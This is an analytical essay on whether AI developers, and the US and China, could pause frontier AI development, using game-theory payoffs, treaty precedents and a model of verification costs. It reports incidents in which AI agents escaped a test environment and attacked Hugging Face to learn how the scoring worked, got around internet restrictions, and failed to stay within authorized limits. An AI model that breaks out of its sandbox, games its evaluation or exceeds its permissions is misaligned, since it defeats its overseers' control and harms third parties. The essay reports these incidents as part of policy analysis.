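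There is also no particular perplexity score at which a model becomes smarter than people. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of how far an AI may exceed humans before restrictions should apply, or agreed way to decide whether a model can safely help train its successor. Amodei would leave such decisions to a regulator. According to UA.News, Altman and Brockman do not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so for now their plan relies on the industry agreeing to it.

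### What does the public want?

In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. About 69% were in favor. But YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably pushed people towards yes. In the same month Rethink Priorities, a research group, surveyed 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research and estimated that 51% of the public would support it and 25% would oppose it. The 18-point gap between the polls suggests that many people had no firm view.

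The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before it published its Statement in 2025. About 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only about 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and combining "not until" with "never" may make the majority look more united than it is. Still, the gap between 64% and 5% is far too large for wording alone to explain.

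These surveys show that many Americans support a halt in principle. They are less informative about whether people would still support one if it lowered the value of their pensions or if China did not stop, and all three predate the events of 2026. More recent polling covers other worries. The Los Angeles Times reported that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, in a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago. People who dislike a nearby data center may vote for the same candidates as people who fear extinction, but relocating the data center could be enough to satisfy them.

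### Do the companies' calls serve the companies?

In 2025 David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Critics gained more material in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. UA.News reported that one of the company's top lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei asked for federal rules to be "a floor, not a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter. He published it 11 days after Anthropic went public in an offering that raised $81.3 billion.

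The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees with the critics. He argues that industries usually capture regulation over years and mostly out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is public and most people are wary of the companies. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that the whole campaign is a trick. It is less reassuring about the risk of capture later, because slow, technical work of the kind Tabarrok describes would settle the details of Amodei's rules. A regulator that sets capability levels will need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies.

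The proposals would also affect competitors differently. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford audits, licenses and embedded assessors more easily than a start-up can, although rules that apply only at the frontier would exempt most small developers. The waiting period would disadvantage the leader most, because it delays the use of the strongest new models and gives rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's limits would let rivals catch up but stop them from overtaking the leader until they had passed the next test, which could suit a company already in the lead.

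Self-interest can't explain every call for a halt, because many of the people calling for one have little to gain commercially. Hinton and Bengio don't run frontier AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, another former employer, of gambling with people's lives. Altman proposed international inspections in 2023, long before the current stock market listings, though OpenAI led the field then too.

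Sacks thinks the AI companies want regulation too much, but Sanders accuses them of almost the opposite, saying they want to slow down and then continuing to race. His office listed statements in which major AI companies had said they would halt or pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely or advanced faster than their safeguards, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". Both men could be partly right if the companies welcome rules that bind everyone but resist stopping alone. OpenAI, which did halt some of its work in September, said it had lost ground to competitors as a result.

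## Can one company stop while its rivals continue?

OpenAI complained that it lost ground by pausing, which is the usual objection to stopping alone. Competitors may continue the same dangerous work, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how they do it. Game theory offers a simple way to see when this objection holds.

### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose to pause or continue. Each number is a company's rating of an outcome, taking into account profit, influence and the risk of catastrophe.

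| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets x |
| A continues | A gets x, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to a race. Whether they can have one depends on x, the payoff from continuing alone.

If x is 4, A does better by continuing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or continues (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises to pause don't solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

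If x is 2.5, A does best by copying B, so a joint pause and a race are both stable. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing gives A an average of 3q and continuing gives it 2.5q + 2(1 − q). Pausing is better only if q is above 0.8. If A had four rivals who decided independently, and any one of them could ruin the pause by continuing, A would have to be about 95% sure that each would pause.

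The commercial evidence suggests a value nearer 4. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (2026) reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. A company that released nothing for a year while its rivals kept releasing models could lose most of its business.

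The danger lowers x, because a company gains little by being first to build something it can't control. Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than lose control of it. Hassabis's offer to support a pause if everyone else joined also makes sense only if x is below 3. But a company gives up nothing by making such statements while at least one rival is sure to continue.

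The table assumes that a joint pause is better than a race, which Amodei may not accept. He calls a pause both undesirable and infeasible. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties would be desirable, and presumes he would say no.

The companies may also disagree about x. An executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated might put it at 4, while a worried one puts it at 2.5. The first will continue whatever the others do, and the worried executive, knowing this, will continue too. So for a long pause, the race probably works like the first case, even if most of the people running it would prefer the second.

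Neither case explains why companies have sometimes stopped alone. The most likely reason is that a pause of a few weeks hurts a company much less than the table's 0 implies, and it can help the company directly, for instance by giving it time to protect a model from theft.

### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A new version of the policy, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

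The new condition protects Anthropic from the payoff of 0, but it also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when every company has the most reason to cut corners. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom allow a long pause.

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay in the Tech Trenches newsletter, quoted the remark. The delay applied only to Mythos's release, and Anthropic kept developing and selling other models.

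### OpenAI stops after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks when they got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. The economic damage was minimal, but in his September essay Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

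OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had imposed a two-week pause on part of its reinforcement learning, the work aimed at preparing its latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

The second stop came less than three weeks later. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*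 (2026).

These were real sacrifices, but OpenAI made them after its own controls had failed. They show that a company will stop when others have seen it lose control of a system. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

Other developers took smaller steps. In August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a version of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

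### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced its delay to pre-training and said that no incident had prompted it. It had already told investors in its share prospectus of October 26 that it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. Tech Trenches treats the two as the same delay, which seems likely.

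Anthropic had work to do in the extra weeks. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. It was also setting up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. If it isn't satisfied with the results by January, it will extend the delay.

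Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It later suspended the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

The 14-day wait is an experiment and applies only to models that advance the frontier. During the wait, staff may still use such a model for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei may lengthen the wait later. Lifland sees value in practicing the technique even if the 14 days gain little time.

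| Measure | What stopped | What continued | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models | Sales of existing models | About two weeks | No known outside check |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | Until OpenAI trusted its new safeguards | No known outside check |
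| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No new date reported | Anyone, for the release; only OpenAI, for use inside the company |
| Anthropic, pre-training | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, general release | General release of new frontier models | Existing products | Until it can detect misuse better | Anyone, for the release; only Anthropic, for use inside the company |
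| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | Safety and security research; work with older models | 14 days per model | Anthropic, perhaps with embedded evaluators |

A delayed release is the easiest step for outsiders to check, but it does the least to slow research. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the run begin. The author still believes that some part of the schedule moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. No such document backs the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from product work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

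### What the rivals did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan website. Google claims the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

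That same month, Hassabis had said that Amodei's first essay "points towards the right path forward". This is not strictly a contradiction, because Amodei's definition of pacing allows new models. But the endorsement is so loose that it commits Google to very little.

Anthropic also continued, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a company can't prepare a release in two days, but the release gave customers who might have waited for OpenAI's next model an immediate alternative. Business Standard reports that OpenAI now wants common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones.

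None of these pauses ruined the company that made it, but they were too short to show whether a company could survive stopping alone for a year. They also make little difference to when superhuman AI arrives. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

### Will investors allow it?

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of competitors who took fewer precautions. A pause also would not reduce its bills for computing. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace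 safety.

Mowshowitz read the same prospectus as a plan to automate AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he concluded that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate that research, and that it won't slow down unilaterally, beyond giving evaluators access. The delay and the 14-day wait go a little further than he expected, but neither means abandoning the plan.

Anthropic's founders hold a special class of share that largely keeps them in charge, so shareholders couldn't easily forbid a short pause. The company could also pay for one, since it had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's account. But investors could still put pressure on it by selling their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money for chips and to reward staff with stock.

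Anthropic's shares rose when Amodei announced the delay, closing 15.9% higher that Monday, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The week before, they had fallen below their offering price of $83, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

Investors had other reasons to buy, so the rise is not good evidence that they were rewarding caution. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of the same day, which forced some funds to buy. Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Claude's abilities may have impressed some buyers more than the decision to delay its successor. The rise does show that investors did not see a six-week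 delay as a serious loss, though a year's delay would test them much harder.

Anthropic also faces pressure to be more cautious. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Anthropic recruits partly on its reputation for caution, so losing the trust of such people also hurts its business.

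### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's case for restraint by a single company rests on what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, and staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

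Embedded evaluators are his best recent example. On September 12 he committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and training and report incidents. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. No comparable promise followed Anthropic's delay to pre-training, probably because a delay, unlike admitting evaluators, would set a company back against its rivals.

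Evaluators could still make a joint pause easier to keep. Suppose the companies in the x = 4 case renew a pause every month, and one breach ends it for good. A company that breaks the pause gains 1 in the first month (4 instead of 3), then loses 1 in every later month (2 instead of 3). It will keep to the pause if it values each month at least half as much as the one before. But this works only if the others notice a breach quickly, which evaluators would help them do. It also requires that a company can't win the race by cheating for one month. If recursive self-improvement let it pull permanently ahead, the others could no longer punish it.

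Mowshowitz thinks the access has fallen short of the promise. He credits the companies for letting evaluators in, but thinks they aren't giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's experience at Anthropic, where the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, suggests that an evaluator may see enough to be convinced and still be unable to convince a rival.

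The White House Accord on Super Intelligence went a little way towards a common standard. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that Amodei's November proposals go further, with compulsory testing and limits on self-improvement. Auditors and committees might find a reason to stop, but their findings won't slow a company down unless someone acts on them.

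### Could the companies simply agree?

A company may lawfully stop on its own, but an agreement between rivals to slow down together might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers could complain that they had conspired to limit supply.

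A safety motive may not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to pause together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not justify a restraint on trade by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. The argument for a joint pause is uncomfortably close to the one the Court rejected. Companies face less legal risk if they share safety findings or set technical standards than if they agree on when to train.

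Amodei described some useful kinds of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need the government's support. The Indian Express reported that his plan would require waivers from competition law and that the frontier companies were worried about the issue internally. Congress could grant a waiver or order every company to observe the same pause. An order would avoid the legal problem, because companies that obey a statute have not conspired with one another.

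An order with penalties would also change the payoffs. In the x = 4 case, fining any company that continues by more than 1 would make continuing alone less attractive than a joint pause, so the companies would only need to trust each other to pause. With a fine of more than 2, pausing would be best for each company whatever the other did. The regulator would still have to catch companies that continued, and it could not fine a developer in China, where several companies are less than a year behind.

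## Could the United States and China agree to stop?

An American law could make OpenAI and Anthropic stop, but Chinese developers would be free to continue. How much that matters depends on how far behind they are and how quickly they would catch up during a pause.

### How big is the American lead?

Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI run from a few months to many years, depending on what people compare. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones on its capabilities index by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap had ranged from four to 14 months.

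The gap in computing is wider. Epoch surveyed large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found that about 75% of the capacity it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China, though the survey covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export limits at the time, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

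China can be years behind in chips and only months behind in models because methods spread more easily than hardware. Chinese developers can read American papers, hire people who have worked in American laboratories and train their models on the output of American ones. Epoch's comparison covers only publicly known models. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the autumn, so the true lead may be longer than seven months, unless Chinese companies are holding back strong models too.

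### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A rival six months behind would not necessarily need six months to catch a leader that had stopped. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled the difference in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In his model the follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. In the simplest version, its progress each month is

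a + δG

where a is what its own research adds, G is the remaining gap in capability, and δ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes in a month.

Suppose the gap is 100 units when the leader stops. If a is 3.4 and δ is 13.3%, the follower starts out gaining about 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if it could keep up that speed. But there is less left to copy as it gets closer. After six months 31 units remain, and the follower is gaining only 7.5 a month, most of it still from diffusion. It needs another six months to finish. The general formula for the catch-up time, where G₀ is the gap at the moment the leader stops, is

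(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG₀/a)

The model assumes the 12-month catch-up time. Gan took that figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had judged them plausible, and calculated that for both to hold, diffusion would have to supply about 80% of the follower's initial progress. With the same catch-up time, the share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

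Twelve months may be too long. In Gan's full model, where computing grows and AI speeds up research, the follower's own research is as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing. Epoch's survey suggests that China has about a fifth as much computing as the United States. By Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, a country with a fifth of the computing and a six-month lag would catch up in about 8.7 months. Learning anything from the leader would make it faster. National totals are a crude guide to what a single project could use, but the difference between 1.7% and a fifth is large. Stealing the leader's model could shorten the time much more, because it would close the whole gap at once.

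Governments could also lengthen the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security, lengthens it from 12 to 14.9 months in the full model. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. Gan did not estimate what either would cost or whether it could be done.

If the leader slows down instead of stopping, the follower can never overtake it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, because the follower runs out of things to copy. In the full model, the leader can do this using less than 1% of its computing to make AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap still shrinks, which leaves the leader less time to react if the follower speeds up. A leader that stops completely has 12 months before the follower overtakes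 it, and a longer halt needs the follower's agreement.

### What would an agreement have to pay for?

Gan's agreement game is a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each country values its survival at 1, apart from any control over AI, and full control at 4. It expects half the control if both countries pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

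- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each.
- One advances and the other never responds: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 for the country that advances, and 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the one that waits.
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each.

Without inspections, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. To raise that to 2.5, they have to pay for monitoring, and Gan asks how much monitoring they need and how much they would accept.

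1. Let m be the rate at which inspectors would discover a secret program, per month, and w the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes in time. A cheat escapes discovery for that long with probability e^(−mw). If discovered, it faces a race worth 1.0, because the other country restarts.
2. Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average. It is no better than complying, which is worth 2.5, if mw is at least 0.383. A shorter window needs more monitoring.
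3. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.0556.
4. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

When the pause begins, the follower's window is its 12-month catch-up time, so the agreement can work. It needs only weak monitoring, in which inspectors take 31 months on average to discover a secret program and have a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough because a cheat has little to gain (3.2 instead of 2.5) and much more to lose.

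Few defense ministries would be comfortable with a 68% chance that a secret program succeeds. If they insisted on a 90% chance of discovery, monitoring would cost each country about 5.2 by the same formulas, more than three times what it gains from the agreement, and neither would sign.

### Why the window shrinks

Both countries stop advancing during the pause, so the capability gap stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, doubling every year. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts just as far behind as one that cheats early, but it has more chips and catches up faster.

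| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.70 | No |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the burden of inspections would outweigh the value of the agreement. A rule that seems safe at the start can also become useless. If inspectors have a year to discover a breach and a country breaks the agreement in month 12, they could discover it ten months later and still meet the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

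Small changes to the assumptions move the date a long way, as Gan's other cases illustrate.

| Change to the main example | Agreement works until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
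| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader, but is six months behind | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month head start is decisive | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and only a 12-month head start is decisive | Month 12.4 |

The planned pause in these examples lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement works until too little of the pause remains for a cheating country to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

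Shared safety research makes a joint pause less dangerous. Gan estimates that it would cut the remaining risk by about a third, which raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for inspectors, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

More equal rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the cost were halved, an agreement between equal rivals could at least start. If China builds its own chip industry, an agreement would become harder to sustain the longer the countries wait to negotiate one.

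Gan stresses that the whole calibration is illustrative. The values of survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he calls the dates conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates also aren't forecasts for the United States and China, which he doesn't name as the model's leader and follower.

Two of the assumptions are especially questionable. One is that being overtaken, even briefly, is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it against its rival's military or computer networks.

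The agreement also depends on the level of risk. The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but the scenario behind the rest of the paper implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone, so its threat to restart isn't believable and monitoring can't deter the follower. The threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the threat is believable, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts for a few days.

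The basic mechanism is more convincing than any of these dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, breaking the agreement gets easier every month. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing would prevent this, but it would have to control chips as well as research. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan set out to test, includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any agreement in the table.

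### When inspection is itself a threat

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified another drawback of monitoring. An agreement needs enough transparency to assure each country that the other is complying, but what inspectors see may also help an enemy attack. If one side needs more transparency than the other can safely allow, they can't agree, even when both would be better off with fewer weapons.

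Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had to let inspectors into sensitive sites while the United States was still bombing it, and US officials had access to some of what the inspectors learned. Missiles in fixed silos were easier to limit because satellites could count them without revealing how they worked.

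AI is closer to the Iraqi case. An inspector who can tell whether a data center is training a forbidden model may also learn how the developer trains its permitted ones, what the armed forces use them for and where an attack would do the most damage. Even a friendly inspection can raise this problem, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's report.

In Gan's model, a moderate security cost would be enough to prevent an agreement. If each unit of monitoring exposed secrets worth as much as the inspection cost, the total cost would double and the agreement could not start. If technical methods could confirm what chips are doing without revealing the AI model, they would help more than cheaper inspectors.

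### What earlier treaties took

Rivals have agreed to stop dangerous activities before. The four treaties below are the usual precedents, but each had an advantage that AI lacks.

| Treaty | From talks to force | What countries checked | Where it fits AI badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water) | 1958–1963, five years | Each country watched for explosions with its own instruments | A training run makes no explosion |
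| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1965–1970, almost five years | International inspectors accounted for nuclear material in countries without the bomb | The leading powers kept their weapons |
| INF Treaty (ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km) | 1981–1988, six and a half years | Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction of missiles and monitored factory gates | Missiles are countable and have few civilian uses |
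| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | 1986–1989, two years | Countries reported production and trade; scientists measured the air | Companies had substitutes, and cheating brought no military advantage |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, seven years before the first American draft, and countries had been discussing the ozone layer since 1982. The Montreal negotiators could move quickly because a general agreement was already in place. Favaro and Clark say the INF inspections took decades to build, which is fair only if those decades include the many years when the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors.

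Three of the four treaties took longer than the three years used in the earlier calculation of whether a halt could come in time. If Washington and Beijing began talks now and their agreement took as long as the INF Treaty, it would take effect in 2033, about six years too late on the AI Futures Project's forecast.

The Partial Test Ban also shows how negotiators can get around a dispute over inspections. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious underground tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept very few inspections. Negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished the final round of talks in under two weeks. Testing then continued underground for decades. An AI treaty could similarly cover only what is easy to detect, such as very large training runs, and leave developers free to make progress in other ways.

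Countries can stop before they have a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests without inspections in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the suspension lasted almost three years. In September 1961, with almost no notice, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. It had kept the ability to resume at any time, much as a country with growing stocks of chips would during an AI pause. Still, the suspension lasted longer than most of the agreements in Gan's examples.

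The Montreal Protocol offers the most encouraging example of catching a breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The breach could be detected without any country admitting inspectors. AI development gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but neither shows what a data center is computing.

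The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that renounced nuclear weapons. A similar incentive might work in an AI agreement, which could offer access to safe models or chips, though a government that already has a strong AI industry would want more.

The INF Treaty is the closest model for a deal between two powers, and its end shows how such a deal can fail. The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. A pause between the United States and China would face the same complaint if developers in other countries neared the frontier.

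### What Washington and Beijing have said

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk, and neither government has announced anything that would stop any AI development. The White House said in September that they had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls the talks an AI dialogue. The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about machines that surpass people.

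Bessent described the plans in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

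Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent security risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. At the summit of Pacific leaders the same day, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

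Trump sounded more flexible afterwards. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on "joint guardrails". He didn't explain what the guardrails were, and said he would reject rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

The most specific result is an understanding that people must always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions. It is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. However, it is known from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports finding no mention of it in written statements from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that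 neither government has explained how compliance would be monitored or which operations count as major. Such a vague agreement is easy to make because neither country has to give anything up or admit inspectors.

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, said that both sides had confirmed the exchange for November 27. The report counted the talks that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led in September as the first round. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A common release standard would be more modest than a pause, but inspectors could practice by checking compliance with it.

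Both governments have reasons to avoid going further. Trump told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent argued that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Leaders who think this way put a high value on control. If that value is 50% higher in Gan's formulas and nothing else changes, the agreement fails after about 12 months instead of 18.9.

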